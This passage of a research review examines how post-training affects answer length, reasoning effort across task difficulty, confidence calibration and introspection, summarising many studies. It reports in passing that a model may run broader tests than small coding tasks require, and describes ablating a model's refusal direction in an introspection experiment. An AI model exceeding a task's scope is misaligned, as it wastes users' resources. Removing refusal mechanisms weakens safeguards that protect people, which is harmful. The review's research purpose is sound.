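The evidence on long answers is only indirect. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) gave 101 research tasks to three agents that search for information and write reports, and the standard deviation of report length was over 2,000 words. Finished assistants can evidently write reports of very different lengths, but this figure includes random variation and doesn't compare each report with the length its task needed.

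### The missing comparison between training stages

No published study appears to have measured how answer length varies with the length a question needs across the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model. Singhal and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF but didn't measure need. Borisov and colleagues did, but they tested only finished assistants. It is therefore unknown how preference fine-tuning affects how steeply answer length rises with need.

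Such a study could use the public Olmo 3 checkpoints. It would also need prompts whose agreed answer lengths range from a word to several pages, and several answers to each prompt.

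## Do models match their effort to the difficulty of the task?

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, often in text the user never sees, so the visible answer accounts for only part of the computation they use on a question. Effort here means the computation a model does before answering. It is usually measured in reasoning tokens, the word fragments that make up the reasoning text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem.

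Developers train this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the evidence offers only a comparison with preference fine-tuning. It shows how well models trained with a different kind of reward adjust their behaviour to what a task requires.

### A reward with no charge for length

Let p(x, L) be the chance that a model answers problem x correctly after L tokens of reasoning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is simply p(x, L). If each token also cost λ, the best length would be the one that maximises

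p(x, L) − λL

and reasoning would stop paying once another token added less than λ to the chance of being right. With λ at zero, any gain justifies any number of tokens.

On a sum like 2 plus 3, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 40 tokens or 900, so training doesn't favour the longer one. The extra length more plausibly comes from hard problems, where double-checking makes a correct answer more likely and training therefore reinforces it. The habit then carries over to easy problems, where training doesn't discourage it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, so if all of them are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some training sets also leave out easy problems. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) kept only problems from the three hardest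 of five levels for its GRPO run, 8,890 out of 12,000.

This argument predicts that models will waste effort on easy problems, even though no rater ever preferred long reasoning. It still allows effort to increase with difficulty, since longer reasoning helps more on harder problems.

### Thirteen ways to add 2 and 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. One answer from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, was 901 tokens long and contained 13 solutions, including one that used binary and Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens.

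They also ran two reasoning models and two conventional ones on three sets of maths problems. ASDIV contains elementary school problems, GSM8K is somewhat harder, and MATH500 comes from high school competitions. The table gives each model's average tokens and accuracy on each set, and the last column divides the MATH500 tokens by the ASDIV tokens.

| Model | ASDIV | GSM8K | MATH500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
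| Llama-3.3-70B (conventional) | 166, 95.6% | 220, 92.6% | 553, 75.4% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (conventional) | 213, 96.3% | 317, 95.8% | 593, 86.8% | 2.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 742, 96.9% | 773, 94.8% | 2,408, 93.0% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 845, 97.1% | 1,056, 96.4% | 2,704, 96.4% | 3.2 |

Effort rises with difficulty. All four models used about three times as many tokens on the competition problems as on the elementary ones. The reasoning models used four to five times as many tokens as Llama on both sets, so the ratio changed little with difficulty. Their absolute increase was larger, however. DeepSeek-R1 used 1,859 more tokens on the hardest set than on the easiest, compared with 387 more for Llama.

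The extra tokens improved accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. QwQ used 575 more tokens than Llama on an average ASDIV problem and was right 1.3 percentage points more often. On MATH500 it used 1,855 more and gained 17.6 points, though the two models differ in other ways too. When a reasoning model reached the right answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. QwQ also gave more solutions per problem at the two easiest levels of MATH500 (3.7) than at the two hardest (3.0), even though repetition helped least on the easy problems.

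Chen and colleagues then trained QwQ on its own answers with the redundant solutions removed, which cut its tokens on MATH500 by 48.6% without reducing accuracy. One of the methods they tried was DPO, with the longest of ten sampled answers as the rejected one. Preference training can thus also reduce overthinking.

### Easy and hard questions for the same model

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models and settings on easy and hard questions. The easy set has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is. It includes a general question only if a language model answered it correctly in all eight attempts. The hard set has 610 questions, from mazes to competition maths, drawn from types of task on which a small reasoning model beat a much larger non-reasoning one by more than ten percentage points.

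| Model | Easy: tokens, accuracy | Hard: tokens, accuracy | Ratio of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154, 97.1% | 4,968, 57.9% | 32 |
| o3 | 235, 97.5% | 6,273, 65.0% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706, 99.3% | 14,035, 58.3% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588, 98.1% | 13,858, 47.7% | 9 |
| Magistral Small | 3,303, 95.7% | 16,788, 42.9% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0, 95.9% | 2,223, 14.0% | none |

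The easy column counts only reasoning tokens and the hard column also counts the answer, so the ratios are somewhat too high. Even so, every reasoning model in the table used several times more tokens on the hard set. Qwen3-8B shows both kinds of error. With reasoning on, it used 1,588 tokens on easy questions and gained about two points. With reasoning off, it stopped far too soon on the hard ones and lost almost 34 points.

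Which model's token use rises most with difficulty depends on whether the rise is measured as a difference or a ratio. From easy to hard problems, Magistral added about 13,500 tokens and o3 about 6,000, but o3's ratio of hard to easy tokens was five times as high as Magistral's. Since o3 was also more accurate on both sets, it is hard to argue that the problems required Magistral's extra tokens. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) also found in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* that reasoning models matched their token use to difficulty poorly, with the worst mismatch on easy problems.

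Within the easy set, effort varied with features that had little to do with difficulty. Models used more tokens on engineering and economics questions than on history questions, with no matching gain in accuracy. They also used more when the answer was a number, even if it was a simple fact to recall. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased token use by about 42. This variation is part of the remainder that the fitted line leaves unexplained.

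Attempts to save tokens can make a model's effort depend less on difficulty. Aggarwal and colleagues compared two methods that add a length term to the reward in different ways, both applied to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. L1 cut tokens by 12% on easy questions and 76% on hard ones, so the ratio of hard-question to easy-question tokens fell from 10 to less than 3. AdaptThink kept the link to difficulty, cutting tokens by 82% on easy questions and only 13% on hard ones, and accuracy on the hard set rose slightly. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink also saved more on easy questions (23% of tokens) than on hard ones (6%).

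### Harder doesn't always mean more is needed

Comparing an easy set of questions with a hard one shows that effort rises with difficulty, but not how steadily. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of ability at once, gives every question a difficulty score. Essentially every model used more tokens on harder questions, and average tokens per question grew roughly exponentially with the score.

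A more controlled test found no such rise. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared two families of logic problems that were closely matched in size and density, one of which took a conventional solving program more work. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on the harder family and 557 on the easier one, and Llama 4 used fewer on the harder. In a follow-up with larger problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the harder family took 19,976 tokens and the easier one 17,889, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models may adjust their effort to how hard a problem looks, and these problems look alike. Or the harder family may not have needed more effort, since a problem that is hard for a solving program need not be hard for a language model.

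Calculating a slope for effort therefore requires measuring how much reasoning the model itself needs for each problem. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the shortest opening stretch of a model's reasoning from which the model already gives the correct answer, and treats everything after that point as unnecessary or harmful. This measure differs from model to model, as it should, but it counts a lucky early guess as enough reasoning and gives no value for problems the model never solves.

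The formula that penalizes tokens implies that the best effort rises with difficulty and then drops, because a model should use no tokens on a problem it can't solve at any length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) supports this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions it got right only some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models left most of the hardest puzzles unsolved despite large token budgets. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and also the most economical. A steep rise in tokens on the hardest problems can therefore also be wasteful, although a model may not be able to tell in advance which problems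 it can't solve.

Models can also spend many tokens on a hard problem and still reason too little about any one idea. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 often abandoned promising approaches to competition maths problems early and started others. The paper calls this underthinking, though Aggarwal and colleagues use the same word for stopping too soon. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong answers in the 2025 paper used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418% more often. Some of that gap may arise because harder problems produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

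### When brevity changes the ranking

Conventional models have no separate reasoning stage, so they do their working in the visible answer. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 standard benchmark problems. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%). Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models and limited the length of their answers, for example to 50 words for a maths problem.

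The length limit cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models lost 3.1 points but still led by 14.8. On two of the five benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones. They went from trailing by 13.1 points to leading by 7.7 on the GSM8K problems, and from trailing by 27.3 to leading by 15.9 on the science questions in MMLU-STEM. On reading comprehension, shorter answers didn't help close the gap.

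The reversals are based on 13 and 11 problems, and a lead of 7.7 points on 13 problems is one problem. Hakim also selected the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the standard prompt. Some of those failures probably came from that prompt's particular wording, and almost any rewording would have fixed a few. The experiment had no reworded prompt without a length limit, so it can't show how much of the 26-point gain came from brevity. It also didn't apply the limit to the other 1,370 problems, where shorter working might have reduced accuracy, so it doesn't show that large models would rank differently overall.

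Hakim suggests that RLHF may cause the excess verbosity, because raters reward thoroughness and larger models may learn to supply more of it. As evidence, Hakim notes that verbosity varies more with model size among instruction-tuned models than among base models. But that comparison covers all of post-training, and no experiment in the study isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning.

### A difficulty signal inside the model

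A model that puts too much effort into easy problems might lack information about difficulty, or might have it but use it poorly. To look for this information, Lugoloobi and Russell recorded the activations of 60 models, the numbers computed inside each network, after the model had read a problem and before it began to answer. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the problem's difficulty.

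On competition maths problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and the ratings gave the same order from easiest to hardest. On programming problems, the best correlation was 0.81. The table compares some base models with their tuned versions.

| Model | Maths: base → tuned | Programming: base → tuned |
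|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.65 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

The signal remained in these models after post-training, and for programming the probes detected it better than before. The problems were written in a chat format that suits tuned models, which may explain some of that improvement.

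The signal also remained after reinforcement learning. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with verifiable rewards and fitted new probes at every step. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, while the probes for human-rated difficulty worked as well as before or better. Probes for difficulty measured by how often other language models solved a problem got worse by up to half in some layers. These results come from one training run on one small model.

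When the team added the probe's direction to the model's activations, pushing towards "hard" made responses longer, while pushing towards "easy" made them shorter and more accurate. The direction therefore has some causal connection to effort. However, some of the shortening may come from breaking loops, since the unmodified model sometimes repeated a single word until it hit the length limit.

In the follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a simple model that used only the words of each maths problem predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the probes. Much of the signal behind the probes' high correlations may therefore reflect the topic of the problem.

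Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared how hard problems are for people with how often the model solves them. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three effort settings, reasoning was longer on problems that people find harder, and this trend was stronger at higher settings. The researchers conclude that effort tracks human difficulty and not the model's own risk of failure. But they also found that reasoning grew longer as the model's success rate fell. The two kinds of difficulty overlap, and this comparison doesn't separate them.

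So the model uses some, but not all, of the information it has about difficulty. To show how much goes unused, Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chose among five options for each problem: two smaller models, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three settings. The router scored each option by a probe's estimate of its chance of success minus a penalty for cost, a trade-off that the training reward lacked. On the MATH benchmark, it matched the 92% accuracy of the highest setting at 70% lower cost. Part of the saving comes from using cheaper models, so it doesn't directly measure how many tokens GPT-OSS-20B wastes.

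### Who sets the effort now

In current systems, the developer who sends a request and the model both help decide how much effort it gets. Developers using OpenAI's models choose an effort level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five, from low to max. Within a level, models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide. With GPT-6, developers can also change the level partway through a conversation, for instance to save tokens on a routine follow-up, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

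Anthropic says it leaves more of this choice to its Claude models, which decide whether and how long to reason based on each request, while developers can set an effort level to influence the depth. Four of its current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject requests that specify a fixed number of reasoning tokens, according to Anthropic's table of settings. The effort level can override much of this flexibility. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says the older Claude 4.6 models almost always reason first at the default high effort and may skip reasoning on simple problems only at lower levels.

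Google made a similar change with Gemini 3. Earlier models took a maximum number of reasoning tokens. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3 and later models take a thinking level instead, which is high by default, and the amount of reasoning varies by request. The level sets only the maximum depth of reasoning (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

The measured benefit of a higher effort level can be small. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B answered 86.6% of problems correctly on three maths benchmarks at low effort, 91.4% at medium and 92.0% at high. On programming problems, where the model had five attempts, the figures were 77%, 77% and 79%. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter maths model did as well as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about a seventh of the price.

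OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models in several evaluations with far fewer output tokens. This lower average is weak evidence of how the model divides effort between easy and hard requests. In the same guide, OpenAI warns that Astra may run broader tests than the change requires on small coding tasks, and offers developers a prompt telling the model to test less.

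## Does tuning destroy the signal of what a model does not know?

The router that cut costs on maths problems relied on an estimate of how likely each model was to be right. Language models also supply such an estimate themselves, because every answer comes with a probability. If that probability is low on questions the model can't answer, a program can use it to decide when to withhold the answer, look it up or pass the question to a person. The program can't do this if tuning makes the probability the same for every answer.

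### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

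ECE = Σ (nₘ/N)·|accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

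Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of 50 right on familiar subjects and 20 of 50 right on obscure ones.

| Model | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, obscure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Surer of every answer | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Equally sure of every answer | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second model is 9 points too confident on familiar subjects and 53 points too confident on obscure ones, which gives an average error (ECE) of 0.31. Its confidences are the first model's with 3 added to the log-odds, the same kind of uniform shift that produces saturation. They are badly wrong but still rank the answers in the same order, so ECE can rise after tuning even when the signal is intact. The third model has a perfect ECE, although its confidence no longer depends on the question.

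### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability c on a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is

−0.6·log c − 0.4·log(1 − c)

which is lowest when c is 0.6. At 0.7 the loss is 0.696, and lowering c to 0.6 reduces it to 0.673. Training that minimises this loss therefore pushes confidence towards accuracy.

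Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single word fragments to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. A correction is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would answer "Paris" and how often "Rome". They could prove only weaker versions of these later steps, so they tested the resulting predictions.

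Each model answered each question 50 times, and the answers were grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. Across more than 650 tests, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. But poor calibration isn't always a result of tuning, because base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the 50.

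Preference training has no comparable pull towards calibration. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A with probability c earns on average

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

which keeps rising until c is 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1 and a calibrated reference model, the optimum is 0.92, still far above 0.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that DPO has the same gap. Nothing in its loss compares an answer's probability with how often such answers are correct.

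### From GPT-4 to 22,267 trivia questions

Plots of confidence against accuracy in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated but the post-trained model was not. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models of several sizes with their tuned versions on seven tasks. Every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error than its base model. Five worked examples in the prompt calibrated the large base models but made little difference to the tuned ones.

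He and colleagues also showed that overconfidence can easily spread from a trivial exercise to unrelated subjects. They trained a small Llama model to pick out a named English word from four options. When the training changed only the format of the reply, calibration on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, stayed about the same. When it changed which option the model chose, the model became overconfident on MMLU too, most severely with DPO. The model learned nothing about law or chemistry from the exercise, so its extra confidence on those subjects can't have come from extra knowledge.

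*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison on questions without answer options. The study covered five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, their tuned versions, and 22,267 factual questions. PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, supplied 12,509 of the questions, and TriviaQA supplied 9,758. Each model gave its most likely answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The table counts an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. The error shares are calculated from the published counts.

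| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models gave more confident answers of every kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident right answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and it rose three- to tenfold. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 500 confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were falsehoods, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

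The exact multiples are less certain than the direction of the change. In the main results, the tuned Mistral-7B makes 1,366 confident errors and is less accurate than its base model. In the breakdown by dataset, it makes 1,630 and is more accurate than the base model on both datasets. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main results and 10-fold in the breakdown. Confident errors rise sharply in both sets of results, but the disagreement over accuracy matters because a drop in accuracy would raise ECE even if confidence stayed the same.

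Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format was responsible, by giving tuned models a bare question without the usual markers. They still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. The researchers conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the effect. But in their counts, removing the format eliminated about half of the additional errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the format has a larger role.

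### Which stage adds the confidence

The five main comparisons can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, but Huang and colleagues also followed two public series of checkpoints. In the Tulu 3 series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, answers stayed about three fragments long at every stage, so length hardly affects the comparison between stages.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of first fragment |
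|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

DPO increased the number of confident errors the most, but SFT had already doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no preferences, raised both further. Preference training is therefore one of three contributors to the confident errors.

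In the second series, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, DPO looks more clearly responsible. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model answered in full sentences, and ordinary choices of wording lowered its average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model. He and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, and found that confidence stayed level during SFT and rose sharply with DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues also found the SFT version much better calibrated than the DPO version.

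These three results all come from Zephyr or its close relatives, so they amount to little more than one case. In the other series that He and colleagues followed, which used SFT and then RLHF, confidence rose at both stages. Whether SFT preserves calibration seems to depend on its data. In theory, SFT should preserve it when the target answers reflect what the model has already learned, but a target answer containing a fact the model hasn't learned trains it to confidently state facts it hasn't learned.

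### Do wrong answers still have lower confidence?

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Most were overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their confidence was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC (correlation with accuracy 0.83). AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. When wrong answers lost points, the team could improve a model's score by withholding its less confident answers, using only 20 questions with known answers to set the threshold.

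Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. They found that a useful signal remains, but they tested no base models, so they can't show how much was lost. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports results from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On three question sets unlike the training data, ECE worsened by 9% on average, while AUROC fell by only 0.6%. A nearly uniform rise in confidence would produce this pattern. On new questions of the kind used in training, both measures improved by about 5%.

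Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found when reinforcement learning rewarded models for stating accurate confidence. If the only reported result of a training method is a lower ECE, the method may have moved the model towards the third row of the invented example, where confidence matches accuracy on average but doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be correct.

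If tuning mainly inflates a model's confidence, rescaling should repair the damage. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant T. With two options, this divides the log-odds by T, which changes how confident the answers are but not their ranking by confidence. He et al. tested several versions on Llama-2-Chat 70B. A single temperature of 2.5 for all tasks was hard to beat, though the best value differed considerably between tasks. The only method that improved calibration on all seven tasks used five examples to choose a T for each task that matched the tuned model's probabilities to its base model's. Rescaling with one number per task therefore undid much of the damage, but tuning had not raised confidence equally on every task.

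Xie and colleagues instead tried to repair a model with further training. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on seven tasks with SFT, DPO or GRPO. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. Rescaling alone should not raise AUROC this much, so SFT did more than adjust the confidence scores. However, they trained and tested the model on the same tasks, and the training included practice at judging answers, so the model may have learned something new about those tasks rather than recovered an old signal.

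### When ten answers agree

Another way to detect uncertainty is to compare a model's repeated answers to the same question, since a model that is guessing should answer differently each time. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that tuned models had got confidently wrong, and 68% of the errors kept recurring. They report that disagreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned ones, which would mean that tuning had destroyed this signal.

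But their detailed test of agreement used only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Such answers will usually recur whether they are right or wrong, and ten samples can hardly distinguish a probability of 0.96 from one of 0.999. The probability itself still had an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B on the same answers, so some of the signal survived in differences too small for ten samples to show.

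Rewording a question may reveal uncertainty in a model that repeating the question doesn't. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-tuned chat version more than those of its base version, which was well calibrated on each wording. Answers that differ between wordings could therefore be a sign that the chat model is uncertain, but they also mean the tuned model responds more to differences that shouldn't matter.

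A model's probabilities are less informative when it writes some text before giving its decision. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, even before reinforcement learning, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to the final decision in almost every sampled response, whether the decision was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, so there were almost no calibrated responses to reward.

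### Probing for doubt inside the network

A signal missing from the output may still be present in the model's activations. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to separate 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.81 for a model they label Mistral-7B base and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. In the middle layer, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. This suggests that even prolonged preference training leaves the signal in place. But the base model made only 97 confident errors in the main test, so the 2,000 wrong answers can't all be its own. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly show how well each model's activations reflect its own mistakes.

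A model can also have a signal that its answer is doubtful without being able to produce the correct one. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among its candidates on PopQA and 6 on TriviaQA. For obscure facts, a model could often do no better than express doubt.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for a more general signal of truth. They subtracted a model's average activations on false statements from its average on true ones, which gives a direction in the network associated with truth. This direction was very similar in the base, SFT and fully tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted to the base model classified statements from the tuned model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, within four points of a probe fitted to the tuned model. The statements were simple, such as which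 country a city is in, so the result is good evidence that tuning preserves the distinction between true and false for facts a model knows, but much weaker evidence that it does so for facts the model doesn't know.

Du and colleagues also tested a possible cause of the higher confidence. Some units in the last layers, called entropy neurons, raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which word fragment it ranks as most likely. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the higher confidence. But they didn't compare how active the neurons were.

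### Models that notice a planted thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can report on its own internal state. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" while the model is running and ask whether it notices an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied the test to each public checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base and SFT models often reported an injected thought, but no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. After DPO, false alarms fell to nearly zero and the model detected some of the real injections.

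The team then trained the SFT model further in several ways to find the cause, scoring each version by its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, in percentage points. DPO on 5,000 preference pairs gave +14, while SFT on the preferred answers alone gave −14. Shuffling which answer counted as preferred brought the score close to zero. Learning from the contrast between better and worse answers therefore produced the detection ability, the opposite of what we would expect if preference training reduced a model's access to its own state.

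Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability. In Gemma3-27B, removing the direction in the network that produces refusals raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. The team suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied any injection although its activations contained a clear signal that weakened in the final layers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

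Both studies concern patterns that researchers planted. A model could detect such a pattern without being able to detect that it never learned a fact, such as someone's birthplace, so the results are only indirect evidence about missing knowledge. They do show that when a model denies detecting anything, its denial is poor evidence that it detected nothing.

### The case for preserving uncertainty

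Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers need post-training methods that preserve the uncertainty in base models. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%.

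They therefore want models to give uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain, which requires an accurate signal of the model's own doubt but not perfect knowledge of when it is wrong. Training on fixed examples of "I don't know" can't supply that signal, because a model may know some of the facts in those examples, and what it knows changes during training. Models that can search also need the signal to decide when a search is worthwhile. Xie and colleagues' model searched only when its confidence was low, and got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on TriviaQA with 58% of the searches.

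Yona and colleagues consider the objection that better probes might find a reliable signal of truth inside models. They support the search but doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact. The results on ranking raise a different problem for their proposal. If tuning mostly inflates confidence, developers can correct much of the inflation afterwards by rescaling, and even perfectly preserving the base model's signal would not remove that signal's limits. The best argument for changing the training is practical, because rescaling needs labelled examples or access to the base model, the right correction varies by task, and people who read a single answer never see its probability.

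Two of the studies above tested training methods with this aim. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. Huang and colleagues capped the gap so that widening it further no longer lowers the loss, and they set the cap lower where the reference model is uncertain. After one pass through the data, their version made only 2% fewer confident errors than DPO, but after eight passes it made 35% fewer. Calibration still worsened, but less than under DPO. Over those passes, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.332 with their version and from 0.282 to 0.391 with DPO.

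*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* adds calibration over the meanings of answers to the reward in reinforcement learning. Compared with the base models, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 64% on questions like those in training and by 31% on others, and it improved AUROC. On questions like those in training, accuracy rose about 70% as much as it would have with ordinary reinforcement learning.

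## Do hedging words follow the model's actual confidence?

People who read a chatbot's answer don't see the model's probabilities, so the wording is usually their only clue to how sure it is. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "possibly", "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". Preference fine-tuning could make hedges rarer in every answer, which would be a uniform shift, or it could make hedging independent of the model's confidence, so that a guess sounds the same as a known fact.

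### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

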